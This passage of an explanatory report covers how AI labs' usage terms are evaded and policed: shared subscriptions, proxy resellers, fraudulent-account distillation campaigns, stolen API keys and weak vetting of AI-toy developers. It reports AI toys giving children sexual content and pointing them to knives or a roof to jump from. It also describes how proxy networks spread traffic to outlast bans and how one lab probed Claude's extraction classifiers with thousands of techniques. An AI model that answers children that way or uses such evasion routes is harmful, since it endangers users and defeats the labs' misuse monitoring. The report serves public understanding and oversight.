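Sharing a login is a different practice, because several people can use Anthropic's own app through one account without any outside software. Some share with a partner or flatmate to save money, while others sell access to strangers. The consumer terms forbid both. A couple's shared account is usually harmless, but selling access is riskier because the seller may know nothing about the buyers, and Anthropic may know only the seller.

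In either case Anthropic sees several people's conversations mixed together, which weakens monitoring that connects one person's tasks over time. Anthropic could connect the Moscow procurement manager's requests because they all came from one person. On an account with ten users, similar requests might have come from unrelated people. Banning the account would also cut off all ten users for what one of them did.

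In summer 2025 Anthropic announced that it would add weekly usage limits to its existing five-hour limits from 28 August. It said some subscribers were breaking its rules by sharing accounts or reselling access, and that others were running Claude continuously in the background. It was concerned about the effect on capacity for everyone else and expected most users not to notice the change.

Weekly limits make resale less profitable because a seller has to divide a fixed allowance among the buyers. But the limits don't show how many people use an account, and they don't affect a group that stays below them. Anthropic now waives the five-hour limit for Ultra subscribers, but only on verified accounts. This gives heavy users a reason to verify, and a seller who wants to stay anonymous would have to do without the extra usage.

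High usage is also a poor guide to whether people are sharing an account. In 2025, staff at Cursor, which makes a coding tool, told a customer that their usage amounted to a request about every 90 seconds, day and night. The staff suggested this meant automation or several users, both of which Cursor banned. The customer replied in the forum thread *Just confused on usage in this new plan* that all the logins came from one home and one office, and that the usage was simply heavy.

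### Commercial and safety motives

The rules could exist to protect Anthropic's revenue and computing capacity, to help it monitor misuse, or both. For the OpenClaw cut-off, the commercial explanation is much better supported. Anthropic's April email said that "these tools put an outsized strain on our systems" and did not mention misuse. Anthropic also let subscribers keep using the same harness with the same login if they paid more. Charging by the token gives Anthropic no new information about what an agent is doing or for whom, so it would have been a strange way to solve a monitoring problem.

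There is good evidence that capacity was a real concern. Axios pointed out that a person might send Claude dozens or hundreds of prompts a day, while a coding agent can generate thousands of requests. *Anthropic Just Closed the Subscription Loophole* reported that Anthropic had already tightened the five-hour limits at busy times in the preceding weeks, a change it expected to affect up to 7% of users at any given moment. The tighter limits also inconvenienced customers of Anthropic's own products.

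Outside harnesses can also cost more to serve than Claude Code for the same visible work. Claude Code is designed to reuse text that the model has already processed, a technique called prompt caching. In Anthropic's one-hour example, reusing 40,000 of the 50,000 input tokens cuts their price from 20 cents to about 5. A subscriber on a flat fee has no reason to care whether a harness caches well, but Anthropic does because it bears the extra cost. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, said he had proposed changes to OpenClaw's code to improve its caching, which suggests he wasn't only trying to drive people away from it.

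Critics suspected that Anthropic also wanted to favour its own products. Steinberger accused it of copying popular features into Claude Code and then locking out open-source competitors. On Hacker News, one user argued that Anthropic could have dealt with a capacity problem by lowering everyone's limits, and that its own tools could run unattended and exhaust a plan just as easily. Another replied that Anthropic sets its limits expecting most people to rarely reach them, so software that always reaches them is unprofitable.

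The reply explains why constant use is a problem, but not why Anthropic continued to cover the cost of such use in its own software. Better caching may explain some of the difference. Anthropic was probably also more willing to subsidise heavy use that kept people on Claude Code than heavy use through a rival harness.

The rule against serving other people through a subscription has a stronger safety case. In the orthopoxvirus case, the reseller's shared account hid who was asking. A rule that keeps each person on a separate account helps investigators, even if Anthropic adopted it to protect its income. The conditions for hosting Claude Code also help them, since Anthropic knows which program is running and can connect each user's requests to that user's account. But these conditions also ensure that Anthropic gets paid, so we can't tell from the wording alone which purpose came first.

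OpenAI's openness to outside harnesses counts slightly against the safety explanation. If harnesses seriously weakened monitoring, OpenAI would also have reason to avoid them, since it faces similar misuse. But OpenAI was trying to win over Anthropic's customers at the time and may have accepted some extra risk to do so.

Moving a product to the API solves only part of the monitoring problem, because an API customer can also serve thousands of people whom Anthropic can't identify. But Anthropic does gain a customer that has accepted a deployer's duties and can be asked about them. This adds almost nothing when someone uses OpenClaw to sort personal email, because there are no other users to protect or identify. It could matter a good deal for the tutoring company, provided the company gives its real name and discloses that its users are children.

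## How do resellers and relays hide who is using a model?

The founder of the tutoring company hides hundreds of children behind one account, but Anthropic knows whose account it is and can question or ban the founder. A proxy service is an unauthorised reseller that passes many customers' requests through accounts it controls. It often opens these accounts with false identities and stolen payment cards, so Anthropic doesn't know whom to question or ban.

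Much of the demand for resold access to Claude comes from China, because Anthropic does not sell Claude there or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. People in the trade call the resale services "transfer stations". AI companies that want to copy a model are only part of the market. According to an article in Lawfare, an online publication on law and security, buyers include professors, students, tech workers and hobbyists. Some customers are resellers who buy wholesale and repackage the access for individuals.

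### One request, there and back

Suppose a student in Shanghai buys credit from a proxy service and asks Claude to fix a program.

1. The student sends the question to the proxy service, with a key that the service issued. The student knows what the question is for, but not whose account will carry it.
2. The operator of the service receives the question and can read all of it. It also knows which customer sent it, unless the student bought from a smaller reseller, in which case it may know only the reseller.
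3. The operator's software picks one of its accounts and forwards the question under that account's credentials, often through a server in a country where Anthropic sells Claude. The student's identity goes no further.
4. Anthropic receives the question, the account's registration details and the server's location. Nothing it receives identifies the student.
5. Claude's refusals and filters act on the text as they would on anyone's. The answer goes back to the operator, who can save it, alter it or substitute one from a cheaper model before passing it on. The student cannot easily tell.

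Ordinary deployers and proxy operators both know things about their end users that the lab doesn't. The lab can ask an ordinary deployer for this information, but a proxy operator has strong reasons to withhold it.

In step 4 Anthropic can usually read the text, but some relays hide it as well. The platform behind the chikungunya request sent its researchers' traffic through US infrastructure and a zero-data-retention service, which does not store requests. Its developers were less careful with their own work, using Claude outside that service through grey-market resellers and fake accounts. In those conversations, they described academic researchers as customers who were sensitive to Claude's refusals.

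### Many customers in one account

Suppose the Moscow procurement manager had bought access from a proxy service that spread requests at random over 1,000 accounts. Two hundred requests would have gone to about 180 accounts. A few of those accounts would contain the briefings on getting round trade controls, alongside other people's coursework and code, and nearly all the supplier searches would be in other accounts. An investigator who read everything in any one account would find few requests to connect with each other.

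The accounts are disposable. The one that carried the orthopoxvirus application was created with a randomly generated email address shortly before use, and it exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. If Anthropic bans such an account, the operator can move all its customers, including the one who caused the ban, to another account.

Large operators prepare for account bans. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes networks that spread traffic across Anthropic's API and third-party cloud platforms so that there is no single point of failure. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. If Anthropic banned 1,000 of them in a day, the rest could take over the traffic by each carrying about 5% more. Customers might not notice, because their keys come from the proxy service and would stay the same.

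When accounts are banned, the operator loses what it spent setting them up, then opens new ones. After the bans in the chikungunya case, the platform's developer was soon using consumer subscriptions registered under new identities, while its end users still reached Claude through zero-data-retention partners.

Deployers, like individuals, can hide in these networks. The studio behind the fake dating apps got its access mainly from China-based proxy networks, which supplied a stream of throwaway accounts. Anthropic therefore had no reliable record that one company ran all 20 or so apps, and the studio had accepted a deployer's duties only in the name of organisations it planned to discard.

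### The distillation campaigns of 2026

A company that wants to train its own model on Claude's answers needs an enormous number of them, so a proxy service is very useful to it. On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese labs, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of collecting over 16 million exchanges (requests and their answers) through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

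The labs got millions of requests through, but they did not stay anonymous. Anthropic says it traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers using technical data attached to requests, and that similar data in Moonshot's traffic matched the public profiles of senior staff. DeepSeek's accounts also shared payment methods and sent synchronised requests. These clues identified the organisations behind the accounts only after the labs had gained access.

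Anthropic's September report covered seven Chinese labs and gave totals for five of them. The daily averages below are calculated from those totals, assuming that the Alibaba and Moonshot campaigns ran for all three months.

| Lab | Period | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July 2026 | Over 151 million | About 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July 2026 | Over 23 million | About 250,000 |
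| DeepSeek | 14 days in July 2026 | Over 12.1 million | About 860,000 |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July 2026 | Over 3.4 million | About 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April 2026 | Over 400,000 | About 20,000 |

The total is about 190 million, nearly 12 times the February figure. The two disclosures cover different labs and periods, and Anthropic may also have become better at recognising distillation, so distillation did not necessarily grow twelvefold.

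Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* that Anthropic had told US senators of nearly 29 million exchanges by Alibaba between April and June, through 25,000 fake accounts. The September total for Alibaba is more than five times as high and covers an overlapping period. Either Alibaba's traffic stayed close to its peak for much of June and July, or the first count missed much of it.

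At that peak, Alibaba sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or at most about 860 per account. That is one every 100 seconds around the clock. No person types that fast all day, but a coding agent can easily send more. The Cursor customer who insisted they were just a heavy user had sent a request about every 90 seconds, so the average Alibaba account was slightly less active than one real developer's.

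Other campaigns spread their requests much more thinly. Xiaomi sent 400,000 requests through more than 1,500 accounts in 20 days, or about 13 per account per day. In one ten-day period, Moonshot sent almost 300,000 customer requests through 5,380 accounts, or fewer than six per account per day. These are averages, so some accounts surely carried far more than others, and they may also have carried unrelated customers' traffic. Still, a usage limit strict enough to stop an account that makes six or 13 requests a day would stop almost everyone.

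When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. Some of the accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so competing labs were sharing the same suppliers.

Anthropic has a commercial reason to object to this, but it also makes a safety argument. A model trained on Claude's answers does not inherit Claude's classifiers, and its makers can release it for anyone to download. Anthropic says its research found that this kind of training, called distillation, can help a model reach dangerous capabilities in biology or hacking even when the exchanges it learns from contain little about either subject. If that is right, filters aimed at dangerous requests would miss much of the problem, because most of the requests that matter would be about ordinary programming and reasoning. Outsiders can't easily judge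 the size of the effect, because Anthropic described the result in only a sentence or two and has a commercial interest in the matter.

### What the accused companies and other labs said

Few of the accused companies have replied. TechInformed reported that none of the three labs named in February had responded publicly by the time it published. After the September report, Moonshot declined to comment to Bloomberg and DeepSeek did not answer a query sent outside office hours, according to *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑* (林, 2026). Alibaba had not answered a request from the Chinese newspaper Global Times for comment on the June accusation when the paper published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). That article quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at SenseTime, who said that distillation was common across the industry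 and that Anthropic wanted to hold back Chinese competitors. SenseTime was among the seven labs that Anthropic named in September.

After US accusations about Moonshot's Kimi K3 model, released in July, China's commerce ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models. It also argued that distillation was widespread in both countries. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated the statement as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*.

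Distillation is common, and Jacob Klein of Anthropic told Bloomberg that the company uses it to improve its own models. Fortune (2026) also pointed out that Anthropic had paid $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors who accused it of illegally downloading their books for training. These points weaken any claim that Anthropic has always respected other people's material, but they don't affect whether the labs used thousands of accounts with false identities, which would break Anthropic's terms whatever the purpose.

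Anthropic's competitors have reported similar campaigns. OpenAI told a US House committee in February that DeepSeek employees had got around its access restrictions to harvest its models' answers, Just Security reported. Google described an attack that used 100,000 queries to its Gemini model, according to Lawfare. That number is far smaller than Anthropic's figures, but it covers only one attack and gives little indication of how often Google's models are targeted.

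In September the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory on these campaigns. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that the agencies accused DeepSeek of running organised campaigns since late 2024 against Claude, GPT, Gemini and xAI's Grok. They said Zhipu had extracted billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus. They also described intermediaries that strip out identifying data, and operators who automatically switched to another route when a provider blocked one. A Chinese embassy spokesman called the allegations a deliberate attack on the country's AI development, and none of the six companies named responded to requests for comment.

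The advisory makes Anthropic's account more credible, particularly about the route the traffic took. But the advisory is only partly independent, because the labs hold the logs and probably supplied some of the evidence.

### Customers who did not know which model answered

Someone who buys from a transfer station usually wants Claude and knows that the route is unofficial. Some of Moonshot's customers, however, thought they were using Kimi, Moonshot's own model. Anthropic found that Moonshot had silently forwarded their requests to Claude and shown them Claude's answers. The 300,000 requests that passed through 5,380 accounts in ten days were forwarded this way. Moonshot also kept at least some of the exchanges to train its models.

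According to Anthropic, DeepSeek did much the same, but more selectively. It looked for people running its models in coding harnesses, including OpenCode and Anthropic's own Claude Code, and relayed some of their requests to Claude Opus. A programmer who chose DeepSeek's model in Claude Code could therefore get Claude without knowing it.

Anthropic cannot expect these people to follow its usage policy, because they had agreed to another company's terms and had no reason to read Anthropic's. The company that placed Claude behind the product was in effect the deployer, but it had obtained access by fraud and presumably did not intend to enforce the policy.

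Some of the relayed work was work that Anthropic restricts. One user, whom Anthropic judged likely to be affiliated with the Chinese military, loaded surveillance footage of a single person from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu and asked whether that person was behaving abnormally. Engineers working on a case management system for a Chinese police bureau went to DeepSeek for help, and one of them built a tool to compare people's movements with police records. These users had not tried to get round Anthropic's controls, but Moonshot and DeepSeek had done so by relaying their requests.

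The relays also exposed customers' own secrets to an American company. An engineer at a large Chinese state-owned enterprise gave Kimi internal code and working credentials from several major companies. A technician handling data for an agency associated with Russia's defence ministry revealed credentials for a government database.

This seems to have worried the Chinese authorities more than the distillation did. China's internet regulator is investigating DeepSeek and Moonshot over the routing of sensitive user data, according to The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic*. Stan (2026), in *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named*, adds that the regulator summoned all seven labs and questioned staff at those two. As of 22 September, the regulator had not decided on a penalty, and neither company had commented publicly.

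An investigation doesn't prove that companies hid Claude's use from customers, and the evidence that they did is weaker than the evidence that customers' requests reached Claude. Anthropic can see the requests on its own servers, but not everything Moonshot told its customers. It says that users thought they were talking to Kimi, but that it doesn't know whether Moonshot had notified them. Its figures also don't show what share of Kimi's or DeepSeek's total traffic went to Claude, so most of their customers may never have been affected.

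Xiaomi answered its customers with its own MiMo models and later replayed the saved sessions through Claude to produce training data. The sessions contained names, contact details and company data from hundreds of users in at least a dozen languages. Many of the sessions came through model-routing services, which let customers choose among several companies' models and are popular in the United States and Europe. Anthropic suspects that Xiaomi extended a free trial of one model partly to collect more sessions.

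Transcripts of conversations with models are now sold as a product. SenseTime bought records of conversations with Claude from data vendors, who had got them from intermediaries that logged their customers' use. MiniMax set up its own proxy service through a shell company with no visible link to it. The service offers models from Anthropic and OpenAI but no Chinese models, not even MiniMax's own. Anthropic infers that MiniMax created the service to collect the exchanges. If so, customers were paying to generate training data for MiniMax without knowing it was involved.

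In a reversal of Moonshot's deception, a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group sold what it described as cheap access to Claude but sent customers' requests to a different model. Its software also stole customers' Anthropic login details, which the group sold to other proxy services. Some proxy services therefore run partly on stolen accounts.

### Stolen API keys

An account opened under a false name has a short history and may have other suspicious features. A stolen API key looks less suspicious because it belongs to a real business with a payment record and an established pattern of use. Anthropic notes that a thief also gets free computing power and something to sell.

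Most of the stolen keys that reach fraudulent resellers come from legitimate customers who exposed them by accident, for example by leaving them in a mobile app or published code. Thieves sell the keys through brokers, and the resellers use each one until its allowance runs out. In the cases Anthropic investigated, the thieves took the keys from its customers and did not break into Anthropic's systems.

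Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment to keep it private, took AI keys from several organisations they had broken into. They used one key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, compromising a French retail chain and probing a digital identity company. Anthropic's records would have linked those attacks to the key's owner, itself a victim of the group.

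The hacker who attacked European political parties rotated through several keys stolen from real customers, so each customer's account contained only part of the campaign. The proxy service used the same method with accounts for invented customers.

Deployers are responsible for whatever happens under their accounts, so they have good reason to protect their keys and investigate unexpected charges. But a deployer can follow every rule about human review and disclosure and still have an attacker hide behind its account because one employee published a file containing a key. In such cases, safety depends on deployers' security as well as their compliance with the terms, and a small, well-intentioned firm may not be good at security.

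Businesses that hold keys for several labs are especially attractive targets. A Russian-speaking criminal who had previously attacked hotel-booking and financial companies tricked an AI vendor's automated testing system into giving up its keys to several providers' models. The attacker immediately began using those keys instead of their own to attack the vendor and unrelated targets. A follow-up campaign attacked about 30 AI companies in four days. Its stated goal was to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. Anthropic says that all of the more than a dozen routes it tried failed.

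## How closely do labs check the developers they approve?

A deployer that opens an ordinary API account in its own name can cause harm by neglecting the rules it agreed to, even though it doesn't have to hide from the lab as proxy operators and key thieves do. How likely this is depends partly on what the lab asks before granting access, and on whether anyone at the lab looks at the finished product.

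AI toys are a good test of this. Most send a child's words over the internet to an AI company's model, which returns a reply for the toy to speak. OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI set a minimum age of 13 for their own chatbots, and Anthropic sets it at 18. But OpenAI and Anthropic let developers build products for children if the developers add protections.

### PIRG's sign-up test

The US PIRG Education Fund (PIRG), a consumer group, tested how easily someone could become the developer of an AI toy. R.J. Cross and Rory Erlich published the results in March 2026 as *How AI models not for kids are ending up in toys*. Its testers signed up for developer access with five companies. According to Landymore, in *Children's Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them*, four of them wanted only basic details, such as an email address and a payment card. Anthropic was the only company to ask what the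 testers planned to do with its models and whether their product was for minors.

The testers then built a chatbot that simulated an AI teddy bear on three of the platforms, taking less than 15 minutes for each. The three were OpenAI's, Google's and Anthropic's, according to *Many AI toys claim to use chatbots meant for adults and teens*, NBC News Clone's rewrite of an NBC News story.

| Company | Minimum age for its own chatbot | Did it ask about the product? | Did PIRG build a bear there? |
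|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 13 | No | Yes |
| Google | 13 | No | Yes |
| Anthropic | 18 | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | 13 | No | No |
| xAI | 13 | No | No |

Google prohibits developers from using its models in products that are aimed at under-18s or that under-18s are likely to use, so selling the bear would have broken Google's terms however safe its answers were. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms would have allowed a bear with suitable protections. PIRG never sold its bear, so the test measured only how hard it is to get access, not whether a lab would have noticed the product once children were using it.

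Anthropic's question didn't stop the testers, whatever they answered. It may still be worth asking, because careless developers learn from it that children's products have special rules, and the lab learns which customers to check. Cross told Futurism that if she ran an AI company, she would at least want a list of everyone who said they were making something for kids.

Anthropic requires organisations to agree to its additional guidelines on minors, but NBC found that developers who registered as individuals were never shown them. If the founder of the tutoring company moved the app from a Max plan to the API and registered as an individual, they could build the whole product without being shown the guidelines.

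PIRG also looked at online advertisements for toys. Sellers claimed that more than 20 toys used OpenAI's models and five used Google's, while others used Anthropic's or xAI's. These claims are weak evidence. Some sellers misspelt the names of OpenAI's products or claimed to use both OpenAI's and Google's systems, so the true numbers may be lower. They may also be higher, because toymakers don't have to advertise their suppliers. Still, PIRG found five apparent violations of Google's ban by reading advertisements, and Google could have done the same. Google did not reply to NBC's request for comment.

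### The Kumma bear

OpenAI had already dealt publicly with one toymaker that broke its rules. FoloToy, a Singapore company, sold a $99 teddy bear called Kumma that ran on an OpenAI model. *Trouble in Toyland* (2025), U.S. PIRG Education Fund's annual survey of toy safety, covered four AI toys, including Kumma. AFP reported that the bear discussed sexual topics in graphic detail during conversations lasting up to an hour. The researchers brought up sexual fetishes first, but Kumma immediately went into detail and asked about the user's preferences. It also told them where to find knives and how to light a match.

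OpenAI suspended FoloToy a day after PIRG published its findings but did not disclose the terms of the suspension, according to *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*. FoloToy temporarily stopped selling the bear. OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI* (2025) quotes an OpenAI spokesperson as saying that the company's rules apply to every developer using its API and that "we monitor and enforce them". OpenAI enforced its rules quickly in this case, but only after PIRG had found the problem.

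One possible explanation is that OpenAI's monitoring had little to detect. Monitoring covers only conversations that happen, and small children rarely ask a teddy bear about fetishes. PIRG's researchers may have been the first to lead Kumma into the subject. Someone has to test a toy to learn what it would say if a child did ask.

This excuse doesn't work as well for the matches. A child might ask where to find them, but a classifier that treated the user as an adult would have rated the question and answer harmless. To recognise the danger, OpenAI would have needed to know that the product was a children's toy, and PIRG later found that OpenAI did not ask about this at sign-up.

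Kumma was on sale again by December 2025, and PIRG reported that it no longer explained how to light matches or talked about fetishes. AFP noted that, according to FoloToy's website, the bear now used a chatbot from Coze, a platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. By March 2026, however, FoloToy claimed to offer OpenAI's GPT-5.1 models. When PIRG asked, OpenAI said that FoloToy's access was still revoked.

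FoloToy's claim may have been false. Landymore also suggested that the company could have opened a new account under another name, which would probably have been easy given how little OpenAI asked PIRG's testers. Or it could have bought access from a reseller, or used one of the models that OpenAI lets anyone download, although GPT-5.1 isn't one of them. OpenAI's reply is compatible with all of these, so it is unclear whether FoloToy ever regained access to OpenAI's models.

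The bear did improve. When PIRG retested it for its 2026 survey, the bear cut off inappropriate conversations even in longer chats, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026). OpenAI's suspension may have contributed, but so may the bad publicity and the interruption to sales. If FoloToy really had moved to Coze, it made at least some of the improvements while using a model that OpenAI's rules didn't cover.

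### Failures in other toys

Alilo was less successful at fixing its toy, a plastic rabbit called the Smart AI Bunny. The company markets the bunny for children as young as three and charges $4.99 a month for the chatbot. After PIRG's tests in 2025, a spokesperson told NBC News that Alilo was conducting a "rigorous and detailed review". In 2026 the bunny again gave sexually explicit answers, and it also told researchers where to look for bleach, knives and plastic bags.

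PIRG tested seven toys that year, and one other, the GoLabs AI Panda, gave sexually explicit answers. It also listed ten places to find knives around the house. The filters on both toys became less reliable as conversations went on, so a toymaker that tried only a few short exchanges before launch could easily miss the problem.

The same month, Tangermann (2026) reported in *AI-Powered “Safe Roleplay” Plushie for Kids Pulled From Shelves* that another toy had given NBC's testers graphic accounts of massacres and sexual violence. The Contixo AI Pixie-Paw, a plush cat, was advertised for "safe roleplay" with children as young as three. Walmart, Target and Macy's agreed to remove it from their online stores after NBC contacted them.

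These examples show that serious failures happen, but not how common they are. Common Sense Media, which reviews media and technology for families, tested the toys Grem, Bondu and Miko for its *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) and judged 27% of their outputs inappropriate for children. All the toys had some protections on sensitive topics. When a tester posing as a child asked Miko 3 for a good place to jump from, it suggested "Your roof or a window" and told the tester to be safe, according to Education Week's *‘Dangerous, Manipulative Tendencies’* (2026).

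The 27% figure depends on the questions the testers chose, and ordinary play would probably produce fewer bad answers. It also doesn't measure how often toymakers violate lab policies, because a toy with all the required protections can still sometimes give a dangerous answer, and one with none may pass a short test by chance.

### Vetting first or enforcing later

The labs say developers must make their own products safe. OpenAI has said that toymakers are responsible for keeping minors away from inappropriate content. An Anthropic spokesperson made a similar point to NBC, citing the company's rules for developers. OpenAI also said that it runs classifiers and acts when it determines that a developer has broken its rules.

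This division of labour has some advantages. A toymaker knows how old its customers are, can talk to their parents, and can limit a toy bear to stories and spelling games, which could make it safer for a child than a general chatbot. PIRG's researchers thought that toy companies' protections made their products more suitable for children than ordinary ChatGPT, although they found that the protections varied in effectiveness. Open sign-up also lets a student or a two-person company try an idea without waiting for approval, and most such ideas have nothing to do with children.

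Nobody checks whether the toymaker has done its part. In a statement published by Fairplay, a child advocacy group, Cross said that toy companies could easily have spotted many of the problems PIRG found if they had looked harder. If she's right, their contractual duty was not enough to make them look harder. Faye Park, PIRG's president, argued in *AI chatbots aren't for kids* (2026) that AI companies should not be able to outsource child safety to businesses that the public knows nothing about.

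The labs' after-the-fact enforcement doesn't make up for this very well either. PIRG exposed Kumma, the bunny and the panda, and NBC exposed the cat. Labs may have caught other toymakers without announcing it, so these cases don't prove that their monitoring never works. But PIRG found Kumma's problems by buying the toy and talking to it, which a lab could also do.

Buying and testing AI toys would not be expensive for a lab. The child-safety groups that wrote to Amazon and eBay in November 2026 found more than 50 AI toys on Amazon's US site, priced from $29 to $499. Even at the highest price, 50 toys would cost just under $25,000. Staff would need time to hold long conversations with each one, but a lab could start with the toys that advertise its own models.

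Vetting developers before they get access could also take less work than it sounds. Suppose 100,000 developers sign up with a lab in a month, and 200 of them plan to make something for children. Spending half an hour on each application would take the lab 50,000 hours. If it asked everyone whether their product was for children and reviewed only those who said yes, it would need 100 hours.

That saving depends on developers answering honestly, since formal identity checks would not reveal what they planned to build. A merely careless toymaker has little reason to lie to a lab that permits children's products. It has more reason to lie to Google, where an honest answer should end the application. So a question at sign-up is likely to work better when the lab attaches conditions to children's products than when it bans them.

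A product is also hard to judge at sign-up, when it may not exist yet. PIRG's testers had a working bear within 15 minutes of starting, but a real toy could change a lot between the first prototype and sale. A lab could instead give developers limited access while they build, then test the finished toy itself before allowing sales. This would take more work than asking a question, and the lab would need to retest the toy periodically because the maker could still change its instructions.

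Amazon now does some vetting itself. Giella (2026), in *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns*, cited Fairplay as saying that Amazon had removed toys from brands including Alilo, GoLabs, Contixo, Miko and Curio. Amazon said that brands selling AI toys must be pre-approved and meet additional safety and privacy requirements. Rachel Franz of Fairplay welcomed the removals but said that a few toys had been missed and that it was unclear how the approval process would work.

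A retailer can inspect a finished toy before selling it, but removing the toy from its shop doesn't affect the ones families already own. A lab that cuts off a toymaker's account can stop its model from answering through every toy that uses that account, including toys already sold. But the toymaker can then connect the toys to another company's model, as FoloToy apparently did, and the new supplier may check the toymaker no more closely than the old one did.

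Lawmakers have also begun to pressure the companies that sell the toys. In a March 2026 letter published by the Office of Senator Gillibrand (2026), US senators urged the Federal Trade Commission to use its full authority against unfair or deceptive practices involving AI toys. A California law will soon ban sales of AI chatbot toys for four years, according to KQED's *Amazon Unlists Most AI Chatbot Toys Over Child Safety Concerns* (2026).

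## How do labs detect that the terms are being evaded?

A lab can buy an AI toy and test it by talking to it, but a proxy service or a shared subscription involves no retail product to inspect. Labs look for evasion mainly by searching their own records for accounts whose use doesn't fit the named customer, though every sign they rely on also has innocent explanations.

### Six kinds of signal

| Signal | Evasion it suits best | Honest customer who could look the same |
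|---|---|---|
| Account and payment data | Proxy services, access from unsupported regions, return after a ban | An employer that pays for its staff's accounts |
| Volume and timing | Shared or resold subscriptions, stolen API keys | A developer who leaves an agent running overnight |
| Similar requests across accounts | Distillation | Students working on the same assignment |
| Signs of unofficial software | Products that run on a consumer subscription | A subscriber using a harness that the lab permits |
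| Content classifiers | Distillation, and forbidden uses by any route | A toxicology student |
| Reports from outside | Products that hide their real use, campaigns against several labs at once | A business falsely accused by a rival |

Account and payment data are most useful when a lab compares many accounts. One unusual payment card proves little, but an innocent explanation is much less likely when hundreds of accounts share payment methods and synchronize their requests, as DeepSeek's did. A lab can also ask for more information where fraud is common. In February 2026 Anthropic said it had strengthened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and startups, the routes people most often exploited to set up fraudulent accounts.

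Someone who steals an API key has the owner's name and payment record but not the owner's habits, so the volume and timing of use are better clues. GuardDuty, a security service for customers of Amazon's cloud business AWS, records how each account normally uses AI models and alerts the customer when that pattern changes. AWS's *GuardDuty AI Protection finding types* lists stolen credentials as a possible cause, but AWS rates the alert as low severity by default. That seems right, since a company's usage will also change when it has just launched a popular product.

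Similarity across accounts is the best clue to distillation. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and show its complete reasoning. A consultant might send this once, and it would look harmless. But if variations arrive tens of thousands of times through hundreds of coordinated accounts, all testing the same narrow skill, someone is probably collecting training data. Comparing accounts is less helpful against a proxy service that sells to students and hobbyists, because their requests have little in common.

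Less is public about how labs recognise unofficial software. Anthropic lists which programs may use a subscriber's login and reserves the right to enforce those rules without notice, but doesn't explain how it identifies other programs. It can evidently recognise some of them, since the subscriber who used the harness Pi in July found that Anthropic billed that use separately, even though Pi connected through an ordinary Claude login.

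Labs built content classifiers mainly to catch forbidden uses, but some classifiers now look for evasion too. Anthropic has classifiers designed to detect attempts to extract Claude's reasoning, and it strengthened them when it launched Fable 5. Another lab tested more than 12,000 requests, each with a different extraction technique, and Anthropic says its defences rejected the vast majority. The lab then ran a larger campaign using the few techniques that had worked.

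The content of a conversation can also reveal who is using an account. One of the researchers who redesigned venoms told Claude enough for Anthropic to learn that the work belonged to a state-supported programme. Anthropic banned the account for evading its regional restrictions, a violation that was much easier to establish than whether the researcher meant harm.

Outside reports help when the lab's own records look normal. PIRG found problems with toys, and an outside tip exposed the misuse of models by staff at data-labelling vendors. But someone harmed by a product may not know which lab to tell. Anthropic publishes an address for reporting harmful outputs, yet its rules on high-risk advice let a deployer disclose that it uses AI without naming Claude.

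### Tracing accounts to one organisation

When Anthropic suspects that accounts belong to a proxy network, it tries to identify the organisation behind them instead of banning them one by one, which it says allows more comprehensive enforcement. A proxy operator can quickly replace a single banned account, and the ban warns the operator that Anthropic has noticed the activity. If Anthropic maps the group first, it can close all the accounts it has found at once. In the case of the fake dating apps, it banned the studio's throwaway organisations and the accounts its employees held directly.

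Attribution also reduces the risk of blaming the wrong organisation. Rival labs sometimes share accounts, so two requests from the same account may come from different customers of one supplier. To identify the labs in its February disclosure, Anthropic combined network addresses, technical data attached to requests and signs of shared infrastructure. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms. Anthropic also compared the timing of MiniMax's traffic with that company's public product plans.

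Anthropic can then share what it has learned with other labs, cloud providers and the authorities. This matters because an operator that loses access to Claude may already have accounts elsewhere. The dating-app studio used other companies' models to edit images and to suggest replies for its human workers, and Anthropic alerted those companies.

The disadvantage is that accounts may stay open while investigators work. At the peak of Alibaba's campaign, each extra day would have allowed nearly 3 million more exchanges. A lab might accept some delay in a distillation case if it expects to shut down the whole network, but waiting is harder to justify when someone is using an account to break into a hospital. In urgent cases, it makes sense to ban the account immediately and trace its owner later.

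### What Anthropic can see in each channel

All of this depends on the lab having records to compare. How much Anthropic has depends on how the customer reached Claude.

| Channel | Who monitors for abuse | What Anthropic can examine |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own app | Anthropic | Stored conversations and account data |
| API | Anthropic | Requests and answers, which it normally deletes within 30 days |
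| API with zero data retention | Anthropic | Each exchange as it passes, then only classifier results and flagged content |
| Microsoft Foundry | Anthropic | Much the same as on the API |
| Amazon Bedrock | AWS | No stored requests or answers |
| Google Cloud, run by Google | Google, with some involvement by Anthropic | Usually nothing, but possibly logs from Fable and Mythos |

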